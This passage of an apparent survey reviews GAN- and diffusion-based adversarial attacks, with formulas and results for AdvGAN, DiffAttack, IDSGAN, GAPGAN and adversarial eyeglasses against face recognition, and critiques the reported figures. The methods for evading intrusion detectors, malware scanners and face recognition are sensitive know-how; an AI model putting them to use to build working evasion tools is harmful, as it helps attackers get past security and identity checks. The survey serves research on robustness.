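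AdvGAN reduced the published network's accuracy to 88.93% with white-box access. Xiao and colleagues compare this with 93.66% for PGD, 91.69% for the optimisation attack and 95.23% for FGSM. However, Mądry and colleagues had reduced their own network's accuracy to 89.3% by restarting PGD many times. AdvGAN's lead over that stronger version of PGD is less than half a point, compared with almost five points over the version Xiao and colleagues used. The result shows that a trained generator could match a thorough gradient search on a well-defended network, although the network still classified almost nine out of ten digits correctly under either attack.

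### Where AdvGAN's parts came from

In their AdvGAN paper, Xiao and colleagues cite Hu and Tan's MalGAN paper and, in the acknowledgements, thank its first author, Weiwei Hu, for "valuable discussions". They present dynamic distillation as their own proposal, but it follows the same training loop as MalGAN. The shared loop and the acknowledgement make it likely that MalGAN influenced AdvGAN, although Xiao and colleagues don't specify what Hu contributed.

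AdvGAN added a true discriminator, which MalGAN lacks, to that loop. Its black-box version trains one network to imitate the target and another to judge realism. Mal-D2GAN later used the same division for malware.

The link to the earlier image generators is weaker. Xiao and colleagues write that Baluja and Fischer worked "independently" of them, and name AdvGAN's discriminator as the difference between the two methods. But the conclusion of Baluja and Fischer's paper, published ten months before AdvGAN, had already proposed using a GAN discriminator to make the altered images more realistic.

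Much of the design of these generators came from research unrelated to attacks. AdvGAN's generator copies the design of a style-transfer network by Johnson and colleagues, as does the better of the two designs that Poursaeed and colleagues tried. Both groups also drew on conditional GANs that translate one image into another. By 2017, those networks could already alter photographs convincingly, so adapting them for an attack mainly required a new loss.

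### AdvGAN++

AdvGAN's generator compresses an image and builds the change from the compressed version. In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) instead run the image through the target classifier, and the generator builds a complete altered image from random noise and the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer. They reasoned that adversarial changes affect these internal features more easily than the image itself. They also replaced the margin loss with the probability of the true class, which the generator tries to reduce, and the hinge loss with a plain $L_2$ penalty.

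Mangla and colleagues report success rates for AdvGAN++ of 98.4% on MNIST, compared with 97.9% for AdvGAN, and 97.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, compared with 94.7%. But AdvGAN's rates are for targeted attacks, which are harder than getting the classifier to produce any wrong label, as AdvGAN++ does. The MNIST comparison also uses AdvGAN's figure for the wrong network. Mangla and colleagues attacked Model C, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 98.3%, so the gain is 0.1 percentage points.

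AdvGAN++ had attack success rates of 20.0% to 43.2% against defended networks. The comparison with AdvGAN switches AdvGAN's results for ensemble training with those for iterative training. After correction, AdvGAN++ still has the higher success rate in every case, but its advantage on the ResNet with iterative training falls from 18 percentage points to about three.

Baluja and Fischer had already tried something similar, giving their MNIST generators the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer in addition to the image. Success rates hardly changed. With $\beta=0.005$, for example, one design went from 84.1% to 81.4% and another from 77.7% to 78.9%. AdvGAN++ also lacks a practical advantage of AdvGAN. The AdvGAN++ generator requires features from the target's own layers, so the attacker needs access to those layers for every new image, even after training.

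## Searching generative models for new adversarial images, 2017–2026

AdvGAN and the other attack generators learn to fool one classifier during training. An attacker can instead take a GAN that has learned only to imitate ordinary data and search its latent space for a vector that produces an image the classifier mislabels. Each image needs its own search, as in a gradient attack, but the same GAN works against any classifier. The generator produces every candidate, so each should look like real data even if its pixels differ greatly from those of any existing image.

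### Natural adversarial examples

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) argued that gradient attacks reveal little about why a classifier fails, because they add noise that it is unlikely to meet in use. They wanted altered inputs that could plausibly have come from the same source as the real data.

An attacker who starts from an image $x$ needs the latent vector from which the GAN's generator $G$ would produce it. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the inverter $I$, to work in the opposite direction:

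$$\min_I\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\|G(I(x))-x\|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\, d\big(z,\,I(G(z))\big).$$

The first term penalises the inverter if an image changes on the way to a vector and back. The second, where $d$ measures distance, does the same for a vector that passes through an image. The natural adversarial example is then $x^*=G(z^*)$, with

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\;\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

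To find an adversarial image, the attack draws 5,000 random latent vectors close to $I(x)$ and runs each through the generator and the classifier. If no label changes, it widens the range by 0.01 and draws 5,000 more. A second version starts with a wide range and narrows it, and is about four times faster. Both use only the classifier's labels, so they also work on decision trees, which have no gradient. But both need many labels. The changes that fooled LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits, had an average length of 1.61 in the latent space. Reaching that distance in steps of 0.01 takes about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries for one image.

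On MNIST, the attack altered pen strokes instead of adding specks. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that distinguished churches from towers in photographs with 71.3% accuracy. The attack changed its prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower.

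For text, Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn sentences into continuous codes and trained the GAN on the codes, much as DeepDGA had done with domain names. They attacked three classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence described a man grilling, all three correctly judged that "The man is walking his dog" contradicted it. After the attack changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the simplest classifier judged that it followed from the first. They also searched for sentences that Google Translate mistranslated in October 2017. Its German translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out the eating.

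Fooling more accurate classifiers required larger changes in the latent space. On MNIST, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found the same relation across 80 other classifiers and proposed using this distance to compare models without labelled data.

The relation also exposes a weakness in the attack. A perfect classifier would change its label only when the true class changed, so the search would return a genuine member of another class. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small change leaves the class the same, and that some of their images seem to break this assumption. A church photograph in which a tree has become a tower is at least a doubtful case. Their small study with people did not settle whether the classes had stayed the same. Participants judged 88% of the digits made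 against the random forest and 71% of those made against LeNet to look handwritten, but they were asked only how natural the digits looked and which was closer to the original, not which digit they saw.

### Images with no original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial images from scratch instead of altering an original image. They point out that an attacker could try to fool a car's camera by making a new stop sign with a different size or lettering, rather than putting stickers on an existing one. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image $x$ for which $f(x)\neq o(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $o$ is an oracle that gives the true class, in practice human judgement.

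Their attack uses an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), a conditional GAN with generator $g(z,y)$, where the condition $y$ is a class. A classifier $c$, trained alongside it, checks that the output belongs to that class. To make an image of class $y_s$ that the target $f$ assigns to class $y_t$, the attacker starts from a random vector $z^0$ with $m$ coordinates and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$-\log f\big(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\big).$$

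The first term is the attack. The second keeps $z$ near its starting point, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third is low when $c$ still recognises the intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image that satisfies $c$ may still not look realistic to a person. Song and colleagues only hypothesised that $c$ and $f$ make largely different mistakes.

They therefore showed every image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and took a majority vote. Workers could also answer that an image belonged to no class. In a trial with real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the votes matched the true labels.

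Two of the target classifiers had certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label of a given image. The other three, which had undergone adversarial training, were the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a classifier of digits in the SVHN dataset of house-number photographs, and a classifier of the gender of faces in the CelebA dataset.

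| Target | Data | Success of small changes to real images | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified defence by Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified defence by Kolter and Wong | MNIST | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained, Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

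The last two columns measure different things. For small changes, the rate is the share of a fixed set of images on which the attacker can fool the classifier. For generated images, the attacker first collects images that the classifier gets wrong, and the rate is the share of these that people assign to the intended class. This second rate leaves out failed searches and mostly measures the quality of the GAN's images. It was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3% against the two certified defences.

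The definition of unrestricted adversarial examples also covers every ordinary mistake. Mądry and colleagues' network was 98.4% accurate on normal digits, so about 1.6% of the test set already consisted of unrestricted adversarial examples. A search through an endless supply of new digits will find more such mistakes in any imperfect classifier. However, Song and colleagues show that an attacker can produce them on demand and choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

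Most of these images fooled only the classifier they had been made for. The team took digits made against the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept those that people had labelled as intended, and gave them to five other classifiers. The three without a certified defence classified 92.7% to 95.1% of them correctly, and the two with one classified 77.1% and 84.3% correctly. When the team also added a small learned change of at most 0.3 to each pixel, the images fooled other classifiers more often. Kolter and Wong's classifier got 63.0% of these images right, compared with 98.2% of normal digits.

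Song and colleagues name AdvGAN and DeepDGA as the closest earlier work and do not cite MalGAN. DeepDGA also generated its inputs from scratch, but they argue that this is easier for domain names, which have to satisfy fewer constraints than images.

### What a certificate covers, and who decides the class

The certificates in these tests cover only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel to an existing image, and even shifting the image sideways by one pixel can exceed that. A newly generated 7 is therefore very unlikely to fall within the certified region around any existing 7, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the certified defences, because those defences weren't designed to stop this kind of attack.

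An attacker could also get past a certified defence by using a larger budget. Song and colleagues raised the budget of a PGD attack until it succeeded about as often as their own attack, which required 0.31 against one defence and 0.2 against the other. They then paired each adversarial image with a real one and asked people to pick out the fake. People identified the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated digits 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were harder to spot than the PGD images but still fairly easy.

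A slightly altered photograph keeps the label of the original, but an image generated without a perturbation budget has no known label, so paid workers decide its class by majority vote. This works for clear digits but is less satisfactory for gender in CelebA, because a generated face belongs to no real person whose gender could be checked against the vote. Using workers also makes experiments slower and more expensive. Another classifier could check the labels automatically, but it could also be fooled, which is the problem under study.

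In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) used the wider definition to set up a public contest for defences. The task is to tell whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. People hardly ever confuse the two, so there are few disputes about the true label. They called building robust classifiers a "conspicuously open problem".

### From GANs to diffusion models

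Early unrestricted attacks on images often changed one property, such as shape, texture or colour, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025). Later attacks worked in the latent spaces of generative models, which from 2023 were increasingly diffusion models.

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to images in many small steps until only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise that each step added. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the network predicts.

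Image quality is the reason usually given for the move from GANs to diffusion models. *ScoreAdv* (2025) says that image quality limited the early searches in GAN latent spaces, and *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) explains that later attacks used diffusion models because they had outperformed GANs at generating images. However, better images don't necessarily make a stronger attack, and neither argument compares how well the two kinds of model work for the same search.

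Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which they believed to be the first attack to use a diffusion model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, also puts it first. DiffAttack starts from an existing photograph, as Zhao and colleagues did, but needs no separately trained inverter. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text captions and works on a compressed code of the image. One way of running such a model adds no fresh noise while it generates, so the attacker can run it approximately in reverse and turn a photograph into a partly noisy code. DiffAttack goes back 5 steps out of 20. It then adjusts the code over 30 iterations so that the denoised image minimises

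$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{attack}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{transfer}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{structure}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{attack}$ is the negative cross-entropy of a surrogate classifier, so reducing it makes the surrogate's prediction worse. $\mathcal{L}_{transfer}$ uses Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image relates to a word in the caption. The attack uses the name of the true class as the caption and reduces the variance of the map, which spreads the attention evenly instead of leaving it on the object. Chen and colleagues reasoned that Stable Diffusion can recognise objects because it was trained on so many captioned images, and that a change that disrupts this recognition should also mislead other classifiers. $\mathcal{L}_{structure}$ keeps the layout intact by comparing self-attention maps, which relate parts of the image to one another, before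 and after the change.

DiffAttack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, which were altered using one surrogate network at a time and then given to ten other networks. The table compares it with whichever of five pixel-based attacks, all limited to 16 brightness steps, transferred best. Lower accuracy on the other networks means a stronger attack. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs and is lower when they are more alike. On unaltered images, accuracy was 89.4% and the FID was 57.8.

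| Surrogate | DiffAttack, accuracy | DiffAttack, FID | Best pixel-based attack, accuracy | Its FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 62.6 | 40.9% | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 38.2% | 63.9 | 49.0% | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5% | 62.9 | 49.9% | 76.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4% | 62.3 | 58.4% | 92.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2% | 73.3 | 20.5% | 99.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8% | 65.5 | 40.6% | 89.7 |

DiffAttack transferred best from four of the six surrogates and had the lower FID with all six. But pixel-based attacks are usually combined, and one combination on VGG-19 reduced accuracy to 26.2%, with an FID of 104.5. DiffAttack reached 25.5% only when Chen and colleagues switched off the parts that preserve the image's structure, which raised its FID from 63.9 to 96.2 and removed most of its advantage in image quality.

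With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding $\mathcal{L}_{transfer}$, the loss meant to deceive the diffusion model, lowered accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.4%. Supplying the caption had lowered it more, from 70.0% to 66.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, any attack. Purification raised Inception-v3's accuracy by 13.9 points on DiffAttack's images and by 21.5 to 55.5 points on those of the pixel-based attacks. They present this as evidence that DiffAttack withstands purification best. However, before purification, Inception-v3 already classified 13.9% of DiffAttack's images correctly and almost none of the others. After purification, its accuracy comes to about 28% on DiffAttack's images and 21.5% on those of the strongest pixel-based attack.

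Chen and colleagues also compare DiffAttack with four trained attack generators, including the one by Poursaeed and colleagues, and report that DiffAttack consistently beat them. However, Wang and colleagues ranked it below several trained generators in their 2026 benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs a lot of computation and rarely makes other networks choose a particular wrong label.

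Other diffusion attacks are closer to the approach of Song and colleagues. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes AdvDiff as adding gradients towards a target class while the model generates an image. *ScoreAdv* does much the same after each denoising step. Diffusion-based transfer attacks were still appearing in August 2026, when *IDATA* came out.

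### An attack on the autoencoder alone

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, kept only one part of Stable Diffusion, its autoencoder. Their attack, LTA, involves no noise and no denoising. It encodes the photograph $x$ and adjusts the code $z$ for 150 steps to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(\text{Dec}(z))),\,y\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda_\varepsilon}{|x|}\sum_i\max\big(|\text{Dec}(z)_i-x_i|-\varepsilon,\;0\big),$$

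where Dec is the decoder, $f$ the surrogate and $|x|$ the number of pixel values. The first term averages the surrogate's loss over random resizings and crops $t$, four at each step, so that the change survives the processing that images undergo before classification. The second penalises any pixel value that moves more than 16/255. Every tenth step, the attack also blurs the change to the code slightly. Shaar and colleagues expected the decoder to turn changes in the code into smooth, broad changes in the picture, which different kinds of network would be more likely to share as a weakness than fine noise.

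They compared attack success rates over nine networks, one of which was the surrogate itself in each case:

| Surrogate | LTA | Best pixel- or feature-based attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 59.8% |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 65.7% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA's gain over rival attacks came entirely from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. LTA fooled four of these models 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best rival. On each of the four other convolutional networks, at least one rival did better than LTA.

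DiffAttack did much worse in tests by Shaar and colleagues than in those by its designers, Chen and colleagues. In Shaar and colleagues' tests, images made on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2 51.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues reported an accuracy of 22.9% for the same pair, which implies an error rate of 77.1%. Differences in the networks' weights or image preparation may explain part of the gap.

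LTA's success comes with clearly lower image quality. Eight people judged whether individual images were original or modified. They took 91.5% of the unaltered photographs for originals, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.0% of LTA's and 19.2% of those from one of the pixel-based attacks. Shaar and colleagues treat this small study as only a rough indication, but their other measurements agree with it. Without the blurring, LTA's success rate from ResNet-50 rose from 89.9% to 98.2%, and its FID rose from 96.9 to 128.0.

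LTA also penalizes changes that exceed its budget but does not prevent them, and the results suggest that many images exceed it. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 20 brightness steps. An image that kept to the limit of 16 steps could not have a ratio below about 24 decibels. The autoencoder accounts for some of the distortion, since compressing and restoring a photograph without any attack gives 25.98 decibels, or about 13 steps. Pixel-based attacks normally enforce their budget by clipping, so part of LTA's lead over them may come from the larger changes it can make.

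## GAN-based attacks on networks, files, faces, speech and text, 2017–2026

Any grid of valid pixel values is an image, so an attack on an image file can change any pixels as long as the changes stay small. Attackers have less freedom elsewhere. Altered network traffic must still carry out its attack, an altered program must still run, and a disguised face must reach the recogniser through a camera. Designers of GAN-based attacks in these areas had to replace the limit on pixel changes with rules about which changes are possible. Many also had to attack targets that return only a label, and several did so using a surrogate model like MalGAN's.

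### Network traffic

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when a connection looks like an attack. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, trained a generator to disguise records of malicious traffic from such a system. They used NSL-KDD, a benchmark dataset that describes each connection by 41 features in four groups:

- Intrinsic features describe the connection itself, such as its protocol.
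- Content features record what happens inside the connection, such as failed logins.
- Time-based features summarise the connections of the past two seconds that went to the same host or service.
- Host-based features do the same for the past 100 connections.

The generator is a network with five layers. It takes in a malicious record $m$, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a vector $z$ of nine random numbers, and it returns a new value for each feature. IDSGAN clips values that fall outside the range and rounds yes-or-no features to 0 or 1. It then keeps the original value of every feature that the attack needs in order to work:

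$$m'_i=\begin{cases} m_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is functional,}\\ G(m,z)_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This rule replaces a pixel budget. The functional features depend on the kind of attack. They are the intrinsic and time-based groups for denial of service, which floods a server with traffic, and the intrinsic and content groups for attacks that break into a machine or gain administrator rights on it. The generator can change the other features by any amount, up or down, whereas MalGAN can only add features.

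The detector returns only "normal" or "attack", so IDSGAN gets its gradients from a second network, $D$, which learns to imitate the detector. The two networks minimise

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}_{s\in B_{normal}}D(s)-\mathbb{E}_{s\in B_{attack}}D(s),\qquad L_G=\mathbb{E}_{m,z}\,D(m'),$$

where $B_{normal}$ and $B_{attack}$ contain the records that the detector labelled normal and malicious. $D$ learns to give low scores to the first set and high scores to the second, and the generator learns to produce records with low scores. These are scores rather than probabilities because Lin and colleagues based the design on the Wasserstein GAN, which they considered more stable.

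Lin and colleagues call $D$ a discriminator, but it learns the detector's labels, and its training data doesn't identify which records the generator produced. It does the same job as the substitute detector in Hu and Tan's MalGAN paper, which Lin and colleagues cite. They don't cite AdvGAN. Image attacks influenced IDSGAN only indirectly, through works such as the Android attack by Grosse and colleagues, which had adapted a method for altering images of digits. The Wasserstein loss came from general research on GANs, and IDSGAN added the rule about functional features.

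The detectors trained on one half of the NSL-KDD training set and IDSGAN on the other. The table shows how much of the denial-of-service traffic in a separate test set each detector caught. For the last column, Lin and colleagues barred the generator from changing 12 more features, about half of those it had been free to change.

| Detector | Original traffic | After IDSGAN | After IDSGAN, 12 more features fixed |
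|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 82.37% | 0.04% | 25.66% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94% | 0.00% | 0.62% |
| Neural network | 82.70% | 1.56% | 48.44% |
| Logistic regression | 79.85% | 1.23% | 34.00% |
| Decision tree | 75.13% | 0.38% | 10.49% |
| Random forest | 73.28% | 1.32% | 25.98% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22% | 0.92% | 70.97% |

IDSGAN's success therefore depends heavily on how many features it may change. With the extra features fixed, the nearest-neighbour detector lost only about six percentage points. For attacks that break into a machine, the detectors had caught only 0.64% to 12.66% before any alteration, because the training data contained so few examples. The detection rates below 1% that Lin and colleagues report for these attacks are therefore little evidence of IDSGAN's effectiveness.

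The rule about functional features also works only if the generator can change the remaining features independently, which is often impossible. Suppose a flood sends 200 connections to one server within two seconds. The past 100 connections then all belong to the flood, so the host-based features describe the same traffic as the time-based ones. IDSGAN keeps the time-based features fixed and lets the generator rewrite the host-based ones, so the two groups can contradict each other, which can't happen in real traffic. Content features have a similar problem, since a connection that never completes can't contain a login. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply the method to raw traffic. Their detection rates measure how the detectors classify edited records, and it is unclear how many of those records correspond to traffic someone could send.

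### Bytes at the end of a program

MalGAN also produced only feature vectors, and its user had to know which features the detector used. Some later detectors take a program's raw bytes as input instead of hand-picked features. MalConv, for example, is a neural network that turns each byte into a list of eight numbers and passes the result through convolutional layers. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Based Malware Binaries Detection with GAN* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presented GAPGAN, which attacks such detectors by adding bytes to the end of a malicious file.

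GAPGAN scales the file's bytes to numbers between −1 and 1 and fills the file up with zeros to a fixed length. The generator takes in the result, $x_{mal}$, and returns a payload $a_{adv}$, which GAPGAN appends:

$$x_{adv}=[\,x_{mal},\;a_{adv}\,].$$

Appending bytes to the end of a program leaves the original bytes unchanged and in the same order. The program should behave as before, because it does not normally execute data placed after its end. The attack is limited by the number of bytes added instead of by a limit on pixel changes, and the added bytes can have any value.

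The detector poses two obstacles to a gradient attack. It returns only a label, and it treats every byte value as a separate symbol, so there is no slope to follow from byte 64 to byte 65. GAPGAN overcomes both with a surrogate that reads the scaled numbers directly. As in MalGAN and AdvGAN, both of which Yuan and colleagues cite, the surrogate keeps learning from the target's labels on benign files and on the generator's latest output. The surrogate $D$ gives a higher score to files that look benign, and the generator minimises

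$$L_G=-(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\,D(x_{adv})-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,D(a_{adv}).$$

The first term rewards a benign score for the whole file, and the second rewards a benign score for the payload alone. Yuan and colleagues added the second term because the payloads had otherwise improved too little. They set the weight $\beta$ automatically:

$$\beta=\frac{e^{\mathbb{E}D(x_{adv})}}{e^{\mathbb{E}D(x_{adv})}+e^{\mathbb{E}D(a_{adv})}}.$$

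If the average score is 0.9 for whole files and 0.5 for payloads, $\beta$ is 0.60, so training puts more weight on the payload, which is lagging. In the paper's tests, adjusting $\beta$ this way worked only slightly better than keeping it at 0.5.

Many of the generator's values were so small that converting the payload back into bytes erased them. Yuan and colleagues therefore set values below a threshold to zero during training, so that the generator would learn to use larger ones. Using a threshold of 0.06 from the start reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.4% and 8.7%, because nearly all of a new generator's values are below it. When they raised the threshold gradually to 0.06, the rate was between 72.9% and 100%.

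They trained MalConv on 70% of each of four datasets and used the remaining 30% for the attack. The table gives the share of previously detected malware that got past it:

| Dataset | Longest file, in bytes | 1% payload | 2.5% payload | 5% payload | 10% payload | 20% payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | About 98,000 | 64.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set 2 | About 197,000 | 6.28% | 36.10% | 77.78% | 98.21% | 100% |
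| Set 3 | About 394,000 | 2.15% | 18.14% | 43.27% | 72.89% | 88.95% |
| Set 4 | About 196,000 | 4.13% | 30.99% | 53.49% | 76.88% | 87.41% |

The abstract reports a 100% success rate with a 2.5% payload, but this holds only for the set with the shortest files. Yuan and colleagues also don't make clear what the payload is a percentage of. They define it relative to the length of the data "for detection", which could mean MalConv's input length of 2,000,000 bytes. A 2.5% payload would then be 50,000 bytes, almost as long as the average malicious file in the first set. This would explain why shorter files were easier to disguise, since the same payload would make up a larger share of them.

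Random bytes also did surprisingly well. With a 10% payload, they got 60.21% of the malware in the second set past MalConv, compared with 98.21% for GAPGAN. In the fourth set, the figures were 57.52% and 76.88%. GAPGAN improves on random bytes, but much of its success comes from MalConv's vulnerability to any added data.

Yuan and colleagues also retrained MalConv and four other detectors on adversarial examples, then tested the retrained detectors on payloads made to evade the original versions. GAPGAN's success rate fell to between 9.49% and 57.04%. The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence and didn't retrain the generator.

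GAPGAN is closer to a usable attack than MalGAN because it outputs a file rather than a description of one. Yuan and colleagues argue that the altered file must still work because its original content is intact, but they don't report running one. Their argument holds for most programs, although a program that checks its own length or checksum might not start.

### Eyeglasses that fool face recognition

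In an untargeted attack on face recognition, called dodging, the attacker wants the system to mistake them for anyone else, and in a targeted attack, called impersonation, for a particular person. If the system uses a live camera, the attacker can change only their own appearance, not the image itself.

Sharif and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed eyeglass frames could do this. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image. The attack started from frames of a solid colour and adjusted the colours by gradient descent. To make the frames work when the wearer moved slightly, it minimised the total loss over a set $X$ of photographs of the same person:

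$$\arg\min_{n}\sum_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+n),\,l\big),$$

where $F$ is the recogniser, $n$ the pattern on the frames and $l$ the label of the person to impersonate. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reproduces, the system took a man for the actress Milla Jovovich. The frames had garish patterns, however, and each attacker needed a new pair.

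Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, used a GAN to make the eyeglass frames look like ordinary designs. They searched the web for pictures of glasses and kept 8,340 of the 26,520 images they found. They transferred the colours and textures of each picture onto a frame of fixed shape twice, which gave 16,680 training images. To keep the designs printable, they printed a chart of all 16.8 million colours a computer image can contain, photographed it, and replaced any colour outside the photograph's range with the nearest one inside it.

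The generator turns 25 random numbers into a picture of a frame, and the discriminator learns to tell its output from the real designs. After 200 epochs of ordinary GAN training, the generator could draw convincing glasses. Only then did Sharif and colleagues add the recogniser, with its weights fixed. The generator now minimises

$$\text{Loss}_G-\kappa\sum_z \text{Loss}_F\big(x+G(z)\big),$$

where $\text{Loss}_G$ is the usual GAN loss and "+" means placing the frames on the face. For dodging, $\text{Loss}_F$ is the total probability of all the other people minus that of the attacker. These probabilities add up to 1, so this equals $1-2F_{attacker}$, and it rises as the recogniser becomes less sure of the attacker's identity. For impersonation, it equals $2F_{target}-1$.

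Training scales the gradients from the discriminator and the recogniser to the same length, then averages them with a weight of 25% on the discriminator's and 75% on the recogniser's. It stops as soon as the glasses fool the recogniser, or after one epoch at most, because longer training produced conspicuous designs.

The attack can change colours by any amount, as long as the changes stay within the frames and the frames look real to the discriminator. Sharif and colleagues also tried PGD on the same area, with a limit of about 31 brightness steps per pixel. PGD succeeded at dodging 37% to 85% of the time and at impersonation only 3% to 13% of the time, depending on the recogniser. The generated glasses succeeded at dodging every time and at impersonation 88% to 100% of the time.

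The gradients come from the recogniser itself, so this is a white-box attack. Unlike AdvGAN's generator, which alters an input image, this one takes in only random numbers and produces many eyeglass designs for the attacker it was trained for. In a separate experiment, Sharif and colleagues instead trained generators on many people at once and found that about five pairs of glasses were enough for roughly 90% of people to avoid recognition.

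They name Baluja and Fischer's work as perhaps the closest to their own. Their own paper, whose first version is dated 31 December 2017, combined a discriminator with a fixed image classifier at almost the same time as AdvGAN, which appeared in January 2018.

### Testing the glasses in a room

Three members of the team tested the glasses in person against four recognisers. For each attack, they took 45 photographs of the wearer and trained a generator on them. They generated 48 designs, printed the one that worked best on the computer, and attached it to a 3D-printed frame. The wearer then stood at a fixed distance from a camera and moved their head, which gave about 75 video frames per attack. The table shows the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the four recognisers, for the generated glasses and for the 2016 method:

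| Wearer | Dodging, generated | Dodging, 2016 method | Impersonation, generated | Impersonation, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.8% | 9.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| B | 98.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 49.5% |
| C | 99.0% | 95.3% | 63.5% | 42.5% |

Sharif and colleagues report that average dodging success rose from 67% to 97%, but nearly all of the increase comes from wearer A. For the other two, the 2016 method already worked about 95% of the time. Impersonation improved more evenly, by about 20 percentage points for both B and C.

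The impersonation averages also leave out failed targets. When the glasses failed to impersonate the first person chosen, the team picked someone else at random and tried again, and they needed 22 targets to get the 12 results in the table. They seem to have run the 2016 method only on the targets that had worked for the new one, which would favour the new method. They also counted an attack as a success when the recogniser identified the wearer as the target in only 3% of the video frames.

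Some failures occurred because the generator had produced many pixels close to pure black or white, which the printer could not reproduce. The training designs contained only printable colours, but nothing in the attack's loss kept the generator within that range.

Lighting also affected the attacks. In a second set of tests, the light ranged from a dim corridor's to a bright shop's. Sharif and colleagues had measured how the printed colours changed with the light and included those changes in the training. Dodging then worked 96% of the time and impersonation 61%. Without the colour changes in training, wearer A's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

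They also asked people to judge whether glasses looked like real designs. The most convincing 30% of the generated glasses did as well as the most convincing half of the real ones. An attacker can choose which pair to wear, so this suggests the discriminator worked as intended. The evidence for AdvGAN was much weaker because its test with people used changes almost too small to see.

### Whole faces redrawn for one target

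In *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network*, Song, Wu and Yang (2018) attacked face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A verification system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists by the cosine of the angle between them. In this paper, a cosine above 0.45 counted as a match.

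Their attack, A3GN, takes in a photograph $x$ and a code $z$ of seven numbers that an encoder computes from a picture $y$ of the person to impersonate. The generator $G_1$ then redraws the whole face. One discriminator judges whether the result looks like a real photograph. Song, Wu and Yang call the recogniser a second discriminator, but it stays fixed throughout and is simply the target of the attack. The loss for fooling it is

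$$\mathcal{L}_{cos}=1-\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the recogniser's lists for $y$ and for the redrawn face. This loss reaches zero when the two lists point in the same direction.

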